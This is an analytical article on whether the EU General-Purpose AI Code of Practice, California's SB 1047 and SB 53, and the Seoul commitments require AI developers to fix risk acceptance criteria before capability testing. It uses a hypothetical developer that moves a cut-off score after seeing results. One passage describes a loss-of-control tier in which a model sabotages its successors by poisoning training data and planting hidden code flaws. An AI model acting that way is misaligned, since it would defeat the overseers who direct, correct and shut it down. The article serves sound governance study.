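# Legal duties to set AI risk acceptance criteria before testing

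## What it means to set a risk acceptance criterion in advance

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid's computers. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. A risk acceptance criterion is a rule stating when the risk is low enough to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. Three legal instruments now address how developers make this judgement: the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. All three call for a framework, a document describing how a developer assesses and manages severe risks. Whether any of them also requires the developer to set its criterion before seeing test results depends on their wording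 and on what "before" means.

A statute binds every company that fits its definitions, and the state can penalise a breach, whereas a code of practice applies only to companies that choose to sign it. The European Commission describes the EU Code as a voluntary tool that creates no new obligations but gives signatories a way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding rules.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence in older safety-critical industries. An organisation sets its risk acceptance criteria while planning, then identifies and analyses the risks, and then compares the results with those criteria.

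### From a test to a release decision

A test score means little until someone has said what it is for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the decision that the test will inform. The developer next describes a threat, including who might do harm, to what, and by what route, and works out which ability the attacker lacks and a model could supply. It then sets a capability threshold, a described level of that ability at which it will treat the model as more dangerous, and only after that designs the test. Each choice narrows the next. In the paper's worked example, the threat is software developers who attack critical infrastructure from the inside, as employees, so a model's skill at moving from machine to machine inside the network matters far more than its skill at scouting a target from outside.

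*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives a biological example in its sample text. The threat is a small group with undergraduate science training at most and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is the obstacle for such people, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The developer then needs a cut-off score, which is the result on a named test that it counts as reaching the capability threshold or as ruling it out. In the sample, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the ability, because the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. For the same reason, a higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and more testing is needed.

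A developer may still release a model that reaches the capability threshold if it adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens, and judges the remaining risk acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, therefore separates two criteria. The first is the capability threshold, which triggers the safeguards, and the second determines whether the model is safe enough to deploy with them in place. Developers have stated the second criterion much more loosely. Among the Forum's examples, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A framework that combines an exact capability threshold with such a loose standard establishes in advance when safeguards are required,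 but not how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four things called thresholds

People in this field use the word "threshold" for four different things, and much confusion about the law comes from mixing them up.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation that brings a model under a law. According to the European Commission, the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. These thresholds determine who is covered, not how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute thresholds should not be used to decide acceptable risk, because computation is a poor proxy for danger.

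A capability threshold is a description in words, such as "can help a novice make a known biological weapon". A developer may rank several thresholds for one kind of risk, making each one a risk tier. The EU Code's "systemic risk tiers" and the "thresholds" in SB 53 can both take this form. Similar descriptions may still sort models differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording on cyberattacks and found that OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much extra harm would follow, so a model could reach only one of them.

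Cut-off scores turn the descriptions in capability thresholds into numbers. Deciding which score matches a description takes judgement, and a developer can change the score without changing the threshold's wording.

A limit on acceptable risk refers to the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from each plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

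For AI misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. With made-up figures, 100 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $50 million in harm per success give an expected harm of $50 million a year. A model that raised the chance to 3% would add $100 million, and whether that is too much would depend on the limit set for acceptable risk. Real figures are hard to find. Their starting estimate for worldwide cybercrime damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

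Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set limits on acceptable risk, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Ziosi and colleagues report that most developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, without expressing risk as likelihood and severity. A capability threshold can still serve as a risk acceptance criterion, because it sets a condition for going ahead, which is that the model either falls below the threshold or has adequate safeguards.

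### A developer with a 63% score

In a hypothetical case, a developer has published a framework that places a model in tier 2 if it scores at least 60% on a virology troubleshooting test. The developer's new model scores 63%, and the developer wants to raise the cut-off to 75% before release.

The developer may have a reasonable argument for the change, but its premises were just as true before the test. If undergraduates score 60%, a model that scores 63% has hardly shown a virologist's expertise, and multiple-choice questions are easier than bench work. One way to judge the change is to ask whether the developer would have made it if the model had scored 50%.

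A developer that chooses the cut-off after seeing its model's score can always set it just above that score. If it does, no result could have put the model in tier 2, and the test has no bearing on the decision. This can happen without bad faith. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that fixing criteria beforehand can prevent this.

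Researchers in many disciplines adopted pre-registration after a wave of published findings failed to replicate. They record in advance what they will test and how they will interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues want the same for dangerous-capability tests, to guard against "goal-post shifting". In their sample text, a developer gives government AI institutes in Britain and the United States a list of five conditions before testing begins, and moves the model up a tier if at least three are met. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks. Another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.

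There are also practical reasons to set criteria in advance. Gekker and colleagues want experts to disagree while designing the test, since a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says advance notice of what would count as dangerous is valuable partly because protections against biological or cyber threats may take a long time to prepare.

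The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic (2026), which wrote, in explaining a revision of its own safety policy, that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies might have settled the matter, but more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had an interest in this argument, since it was justifying a change to its own commitments, but the problem is real. A cut-off chosen two years ago may now measure textbook knowledge that every new model has.

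A developer that cannot move the 60% cut-off also has a reason to want a lower score, and Koessler and colleagues concede that limits on risk create an incentive to produce low estimates. Scores are easy to influence through the choice of testing conditions. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' illustrative tables, the same model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional software to help it work through the task, and 63.7% when it also has more resources and the testers count the best of five attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure, 58.9% to 68.5%, includes 60%. A fixed cut-off therefore constrains the developer very little unless the developer also fixes the testing conditions in advance. The criterion also needs a safety margin between the measured result and the limit to allow for weak testing, later improvement and failed safeguards.

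Some criteria can permit more risk over time even though their wording stays the same. Several developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total keeps growing.

These objections are good reasons to revise criteria often, provided developers do so between models and explain why. They give little support to the developer with the 63% score. Anthropic says it responded to ambiguous results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, whereas this developer wants to resolve the doubt in its model's favour.

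### Three senses of "in advance"

The developer could truthfully say that it set the 75% cut-off in advance, because it did so before release. "In advance" can mean before testing, before release or before publication, and only the first prevents a developer from fitting the criterion to the result. Setting the criterion before release ensures that the release decision follows a stated standard, but the developer may have written that standard after seeing the result. If the criterion only has to exist before publication, the model report (the document about one model's risk assessment) will contain a standard, but nothing more is ensured. A reader who sees "cut-off 75%, score 63%" in such a report cannot tell which number came first. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers state whether they defined their score ranges before or after running the test.

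Developers test early versions of a model as well as the final one, and a company that has seen an unfinished version score 58% can roughly predict the final score. The safest reading of "before testing" is therefore before the developer has any results from that model, including its early versions. When outsiders learn of the criterion is a separate question. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so a change made just before release could become public weeks after the model does.

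### Five questions

Any law or framework in this area can be assessed on five points: whether a criterion must exist, whether it must be measurable, whether the developer must fix it before the results are known, whether it must determine what happens next, and whether outsiders must be able to see it and any changes to it.

The developer in the example has a criterion, since its framework ties a score to a tier. The criterion is also measurable, far more so than a phrase like "meaningful help to a novice", if the framework also names the test version and the conditions for running it. Gekker and colleagues offer a useful standard, which is that experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

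Of the two cut-offs, only the 60% one meets the requirement to set the criterion before testing. The developer could keep 60% for this model, treat the model as tier 2, and adopt 75% for the next model before testing it.

The criterion constrains the developer only if tier 2 restricts what it may do, which the example leaves open. If a tier 2 model can't be released until specified safeguards have passed specified checks, the 63% result restricts release. If tier 2 leads only to further internal review, the developer has classified its model but remains free to do as it likes.

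Outsiders can see the 60% cut-off because the framework is public. They can see the change only if the developer publishes the old number next to the new one, with the date of the change, the date of the test and the reason. If the developer just replaces the framework on its website, later readers will find a 75% cut-off and a model that scored 63%, with no sign that the cut-off changed.

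## Promises and drafts, May 2024 to June 2025

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, promised to decide how much risk would be too much. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would "set out thresholds at which severe risks" from its models, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would then assess whether a model had breached them. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, announced that the companies would publish frameworks containing these thresholds before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. The companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

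The companies had promised to adopt a risk acceptance criterion and obey it, but the commitments were much less strict about what the criterion had to look like, and nobody defined "severe" or "adequately". *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces a footnote that let companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which the model would be used. The footnote added that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds. Either a yearly limit on expected deaths or a sentence about helping novices make weapons would have qualified.

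The commitments also set no stage of training or testing by which a company must define its thresholds, although they call the thresholds "pre-defined" when describing what the company will do if a model exceeds them. The developer with the 63% score could have raised its cut-off to 75% a week before release and still claimed to have complied.

Each company would choose its own thresholds, taking input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The countries at Seoul also aimed to develop proposals for thresholds with companies, academics and civil society in time for the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. None of this was binding. A company that missed the deadline or ignored its own threshold risked embarrassment but no formal penalty.

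### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislators were already working on a bill that would have made some of these promises compulsory. The version that State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed used a capability threshold, which a model met by receiving a "positive safety determination". The law firm Foley & Lardner explained in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* that the developer had to reasonably believe the model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

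SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, reached the governor in September 2024. It relied on a more familiar legal idea, the unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

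The bill required most of the preparation to happen before training began. By then the developer needed protection against theft of the model, a way to shut it down completely, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model, or a version that someone else derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to describe in detail how the tests accounted for changes people might make after training, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for the developer or an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed them.

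The bill's second set of duties applied after training. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill barred such use as well as release, so the ban also covered models used only by a company's own staff.

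SB 1047 was stricter on timing than anything companies had promised at Seoul, because it required a developer to write its testing procedure before the model existed, which prevented it from fitting the procedure to the model's results. The bill's weakness was that it required a procedure for evaluating unreasonable risk but did not require the developer to say which result would show one. A developer could have specified a virology test before training, run it faithfully, and only then argued about whether a score of 63% showed unreasonable risk. The rule about objective drafting somewhat weakens this reading, since an outsider would struggle to check a decision procedure without a threshold. But an outsider could still confirm that the developer had run the test, and a court might have thought that enough to satisfy the rule.

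The bill let developers modify the protocol by a procedure described in the protocol itself. They had to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was available and five years afterwards. The developer that moved its cut-off from 60% to 75% would have left a dated record of the change for the state's Attorney General.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions"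 of a large system. Finally, he worried about innovation in California, which he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The first of these objections, about the compute threshold, would be a reason to widen the law or pick a better measure. It has no bearing on whether a covered developer should write down its tests before training, and Newsom did not attack that requirement. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. The part of his message relevant to acceptance criteria is his demand that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Legislators would have needed such evidence to define an unreasonable risk precisely, and there was little of it in 2024.

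Senator Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a statement that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He was right about acceptance criteria. After September 2024, the Seoul commitments were the main source of any expectation that American developers set such criteria, and the most detailed work on turning that expectation into rules moved to Brussels.

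### Acceptance criteria in the drafts of the EU Code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to such models, but it does not state how much systemic risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, chose independent experts to write a code of practice that companies could follow to meet this duty. The experts wrote successive drafts and took comments from hundreds of participants.

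Their first draft, in November 2024, borrowed the idea from the Seoul commitments. Developers would sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, including at least one tier at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The drafters did not know what those tiers should be and asked readers whether a standard was starting to form. The draft also allowed a way around the tiers, because a developer that had halted a model under its own rules could resume by improving its safeguards or presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

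The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the European Commission published on 19 December, closed most of that gap. To resume, a developer would need appropriate mitigations and then a new assessment showing the risk was below the unacceptable level. Developers would have to define an unacceptable tier for every systemic risk they identified and justify where they set it, and the draft included a performance indicator with a target of 100%. Two other features made this the most demanding of the drafts.

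One feature was a common scale. Where possible, developers would define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" and follow any guidance from the AI Office, including guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable. A public authority could then have set the limit, or at least pushed every company towards the same one. The other feature was timing. A developer had to have its framework ready, and its tests designed and tried out, before it started a final training run. It would later compare the test results with "pre-defined" tiers. Together, these provisions required developers to define their tiers before the model was finished. They did not require a cut-off score for each tier, since a developer could define a tier by a harmful scenario or by expected harm. The provisions on improving the framework also did not rule out a change during testing.

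The drafters also dropped the first draft's requirement at this stage that a company send the AI Office the same report it used for its own decision. Some respondents had objected that legal departments would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The drafters asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision.

### Measurable tiers, and a weaker link to the decision

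The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, made "systemic risk acceptance criteria" the name of a measure. The measure required developers to describe and justify their criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. For a list of selected risks, the criteria had to include measurable tiers, with at least one tier defined as unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. Developers also had to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome, for instance by describing how the harm would come about.

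The drafters offered two partial examples. In the first, a model reaches the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks if it can fully automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Before a model reaches that tier, the developer must have security that meets a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. The drafters noted that such security did not yet exist, so a developer that adopted this tier would have committed itself to keeping its models below it until the security was invented. In the second example, which concerns loss of control, a model is in the unacceptable tier if it sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data and planting hidden flaws in the code that runs them. The safeguards are there to keep any model from reaching that tier.

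Neither example names a test or a score. The drafters warned that the examples illustrated structure, not the right level of detail, so it would be unfair to read them as a definition of "measurable". Still, two companies could disagree about whether the same model worked at "a scale typical of" a state organisation. The draft's "systemic risk indicators", quantitative measures of a model's progress towards a tier, were the closest it came to a cut-off score. Developers had to make their best efforts to use these indicators for the selected risks, but only had to "consider" defining one for every tier.

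The draft was more specific about the safety margin. The margin had to be wide enough to account for tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after release, general uncertainty, and the past inaccuracy of similar assessments. The developer would express it as a number where possible.

Other changes favoured developers. The drafters removed the common scale because they decided it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. They made tiers optional for risks outside the selected list after respondents said tiers might not suit every kind of risk. They also removed the performance indicators, explaining that companies could meet many of those for testing without doing the work well. The deadline for the framework changed too. A developer had to have one in place when planning a model's development, and at the latest four weeks after notifying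 the AI Office about the model. The law ties that notice to the amount of computation used to train the model, so the latest permitted date no longer depended on when the final training run started.

The third draft still called the criteria "pre-defined", but developers would use the comparison of a model's risk with those criteria only "to inform" their decision on whether to proceed. That wording alone would have let a company release a model it had placed in an unacceptable tier. A later measure required developers to reduce any unacceptable risk to an acceptable level, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then repeat the analysis before proceeding.

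Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent. In its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), the company was less happy with the selected risks, two of which it considered among the most problematic categories, and with weaker transparency overall.

The next section covers the final text of July 2025, which is available in an unofficial copy kept by one of the vice-chairs, Alexander Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*. The final text kept the drafts' acceptance criteria, tiers and duty to justify both. It also kept the third draft's changelog, in which a developer explains and dates each update to its framework. Developers no longer had to describe the safeguards for each tier in as much detail as the science allowed, and could instead give a "high-level description". A framework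 no longer had to state the conditions under which development would stop. The largest loss was the requirement for an unacceptable tier, since the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires only that a developer's tiers include at least one that the model has not reached.

Companies now commit to deciding whether to proceed "based on" the determination of acceptable risk, which is stronger than the third draft, where the determination only had to inform the decision. But the commitment omits the word "pre-defined". Developers promise to specify criteria and to determine whether the risks are acceptable, in no stated order.

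### Who should set the limit, and in what form

These revisions reflected a disagreement about what form limits should take. A limit on risk itself might state that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues preferred such limits in principle because they directly address what people care about, though, as noted earlier, they advised using them mainly as a basis for capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a guess about which abilities would produce that much harm. Risk limits are harder to apply reliably, because testers can observe an ability far more easily than they can estimate the probability of an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

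The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, gave more weight to that drawback and considered risk thresholds hard to apply for now. It had an interest in the outcome, because any threshold would bind its members. But thresholds are in fact hard to apply, especially for biological weapons, and a company that must set one without good evidence may choose a number that lets it proceed.

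Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, responded differently to the same lack of data. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they urged companies and governments to aim for thresholds that were "good, not perfect", and proposed some of their own across eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to deception and discrimination. They argued against waiting because a threshold is supposed to prevent an intolerable outcome, and the data needed to make it precise might come only from the harm itself. This argument is persuasive for the gravest risks, where one event is too many, but less so for discrimination or economic disruption, where harm builds up gradually and regulators can learn from early cases without accepting a disaster.

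Who should decide is a separate question, though people often treated the two as one. Koessler and colleagues argued that regulators were ultimately the most legitimate actors to define limits on risk, and asked them to start exploring how to do it. How much danger the public should bear in return for a useful technology is a question of values, and a company that profits from the technology is badly placed to answer it for everyone else. The argument for letting companies decide, at least at first, is that they know their models best and can revise a poor threshold in weeks. The EU drafters accepted part of that argument when they gave up the common scale.

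The practical problems with risk estimates leave this second question open, because a regulator that could not quantify acceptable risk could still define a capability threshold in words and apply it to every developer. The second draft allowed for this. Without a shared threshold, each company chooses its own tiers, and one may release a model that another would have held back, even if both follow their own frameworks.

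### "Trust but verify"

In California, Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with academics and other experts. He turned to a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill and summarized its approach as "trust but verify".

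The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued for transparency because developers knew the most about the dangers of their models and how well their safeguards worked, but disclosed this information unevenly. It cited the tobacco industry, whose companies kept evidence of their products' harm from the public for decades. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, and that the state support this with independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents after release. Its discussion of thresholds was mostly about which developers a law should cover. The report partly accepted Newsom's complaint, treating training computation as a useful measure that lawmakers should generally combine with others.

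This was a more modest programme than SB 1047. It would let developers decide what risk was acceptable and give others the means to check what they said about it. That has advantages when nobody can defend a particular threshold, because a legislature can require honesty about a test before it knows what the pass mark should be. It also matters more under this approach whether developers set their criteria before testing. An independent evaluator can confirm a score by repeating the test, but only a dated copy of the criterion would show that it came before the first result, and the programme's general call for transparency did not specify one. By then Wiener was pursuing SB 53, a narrower bill built around disclosure.

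## The EU Code of Practice and its acceptance criteria, July 2025

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, which together require a signatory to write down its risk acceptance criteria, judge each model against them and hold back a model that fails. Because of the Code's deadlines, a developer will usually have written criteria before its main tests, but no rule in the chapter expressly stops the developer from changing the criteria after seeing the results.

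### Who signed

The chapter concerns only companies whose models carry systemic risk under the AI Act. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the drafters expected this to mean 5 to 15 companies at any time, although the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations already covered about 33 models. The drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

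The latest copy of the European Commission's list has 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy had 28 names. Eight have since gone and one company has joined, but the large developers are the same. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it had said it would on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI has therefore made the same commitments on acceptance criteria as Google.

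Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that the list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Companies that did not sign must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Act if they offer models with such risks in the EU. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must argue that their alternative means of compliance are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument. They have not promised to define tiers or acceptance criteria. The Commission said that until August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

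### What a developer has to write down

Measure 1.1 requires a developer to describe and justify the criteria in its framework, and to outline the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier. The developer must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. To do this, it has to define at least one tier beyond that one, because nobody can forecast when a model will reach an undefined tier.

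Under Measure 4.1, developers must define the tiers in their acceptance criteria by what a model can do, and may add what it tends to do or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this ensures that the risk is acceptable. For example, a framework that lets a tier 2 model go ahead whenever a safety committee approves it would describe a procedure without explaining how that procedure keeps the risk acceptable.

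For four risks, tiers are compulsory. Appendix 1.4 calls these the specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Every developer must assess these four risks for every model. It must assess other risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health, only if its own search identifies them as systemic. Where tiers are unsuitable for these additional risks, it may use other criteria.

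The drafters did not explain the difference in the final text, but the nature of the risks may explain it. Testers can ask a model to find a software flaw or troubleshoot a virology experiment, then rank the results. The danger to privacy depends much more on who uses a model and on what data, so ranking the model's abilities would reveal little about it. Manipulation fits this explanation least well, since the harm described in Appendix 1.4 develops over long conversations with people who may not notice it, and testing for that is slow. The rule makes no allowance for this difficulty, and a developer with no manipulation tiers, such as OpenAI in its published 2026 framework, can't rely on the exception for unsuitable risks.

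Developers choose where to set their risk tiers. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch organisation, objects that letting them decide which systemic risks are acceptable adds a category to the AI Act and creates "a dangerous sliding scale". The objection to developers making that decision is fair. But the Act requires them to mitigate systemic risks, and no safeguard removes such a risk entirely, so every developer has to stop mitigating at some level of risk. The Code at least requires signatories to state that level and explain why they chose it.

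The Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin in case the model's capabilities later improve, the risk assessment is weak or safeguards fail. The final text dropped an earlier draft's requirement to express this margin as a number where possible.

The margin matters to the hypothetical developer whose model scored 63% and who wants to raise its cut-off from 60% to 75%. The new cut-off would be twelve points above the model's score, but in the illustrative table from McCaslin and colleagues, better testing conditions alone raised one model's score by more than sixteen points. The developer would have to show that it had already tested its model under equally good conditions, or that further gains of this size were unlikely.

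### What "measurable" demands

Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but a rating in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", is enough. The word "measurable" in Measure 4.1 therefore seems to add little.

However, Measure 3.4 covers the likelihood and severity of harm, while the rule on tiers covers what the model can do. A developer may therefore call the biological risk "moderate" and still put a model in tier 2 at a score of 60%. It cannot define tier 2 simply as "critical risk", because tiers must be based on capabilities and a risk estimate is only an optional addition.

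The chapter's glossary does not define "measurable". The loosest reading requires only that experts can discuss whether a model has reached a tier, so "gives novices meaningful help" would qualify. The strictest requires the developer to name a test, the conditions for running it and a score. The rest of the chapter supports something in between. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that other researchers can get consistent results under the same conditions. This would be of little use if two teams could get the same results and still disagree about the tier. But the chapter also accepts methods whose findings cannot always be reduced to one number, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model and studies of how much it helps people. So "measurable" probably requires the developer to state how the evidence will determine a model's tier, but not to set a single cut-off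 score.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown how a developer might do this in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). One tier covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost. That description is open to argument, but METR ties it to a test result that another team could check: the model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Even METR, a specialist group with no product to release, found it hard to set a measurable test for every tier. It warns that its descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier, and that the document may not fully meet the Code.

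The Code is less clear about where the cut-off score must appear. The glossary describes the tiers as "defined in the Framework", but the Code does not explicitly require the framework to include the score. A developer might define tier 2 in the framework as "expert-level virology troubleshooting" and keep the 60% cut-off in an internal test plan. It could then argue that raising the cut-off to 75% left the framework unchanged and needed no changelog entry. The better reading is that a tier must be measurable as the framework defines it, so the framework should include the means of measuring it, but the opposite reading is arguable.

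### From a tier to a decision

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing a model, using it internally or releasing it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must add safeguards and, as far as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. It must then repeat the whole assessment.

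Reaching a tier does not in itself stop a release. Suppose the developer with the 63% score keeps its 60% cut-off, and its framework allows it to release a tier 2 model only with filters that withstand determined attempts to bypass them. The developer must build the filters, test them against such attempts and then reassess the risk. The Code ties the release decision to the developer's own criteria, so it does not make the decision any stricter than those criteria.

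Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in detail, in its Model Report to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used and how it decided to proceed. The developer normally sends the report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, it may send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must provide this explanation in an interim report without delay.

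The developer also has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It might write that its argument fails if outsiders find a reliable way past the filters, or if new tools raise the virology score above 70%. If any of these conditions occurs, it must assess the model again and update the report. The developer therefore commits itself before seeing later evidence, but this commitment does not cover the tests that supported the release.

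Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that safety involves taking positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels developers to disclose these as decisions. For signatories this is partly wrong, since they must justify their criteria and explain how they decided to proceed. Under Measure 10.1, they must also keep a record of key decisions in their risk assessment and show it to the AI Office on request. The criticism is stronger for alternatives a developer rejected. A developer can justify a 75% cut-off at length in its Model Report without mentioning that it once preferred 60%.

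### The deadlines in a dated example

A developer's deadline for having a framework depends on when it must notify the Commission about the model. The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires notice within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, because they allocate computing power before it starts. A developer may therefore learn that it has to give notice before the run begins. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

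Measure 1.1 then requires the developer to have confirmed its framework both no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirmation means that the necessary people in the company have approved the framework.

Suppose a new signatory with no framework plans a model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train:

| Date | Event |
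|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | The developer estimates that training will pass the compute threshold |
| 8 September | The pre-training run starts |
| 15 September | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 13 October | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 20 October | Last day to give the AI Office the full framework, if the developer confirmed it on 13 October |
| 2–27 February 2026 | The developer runs its main tests, and the model scores 63% |
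| 2 March | Two weeks before release |
| 16 March | Release |

The developer must confirm its framework sixteen weeks before the main tests begin, so in the ordinary sense of the words, it has set its tiers before testing.

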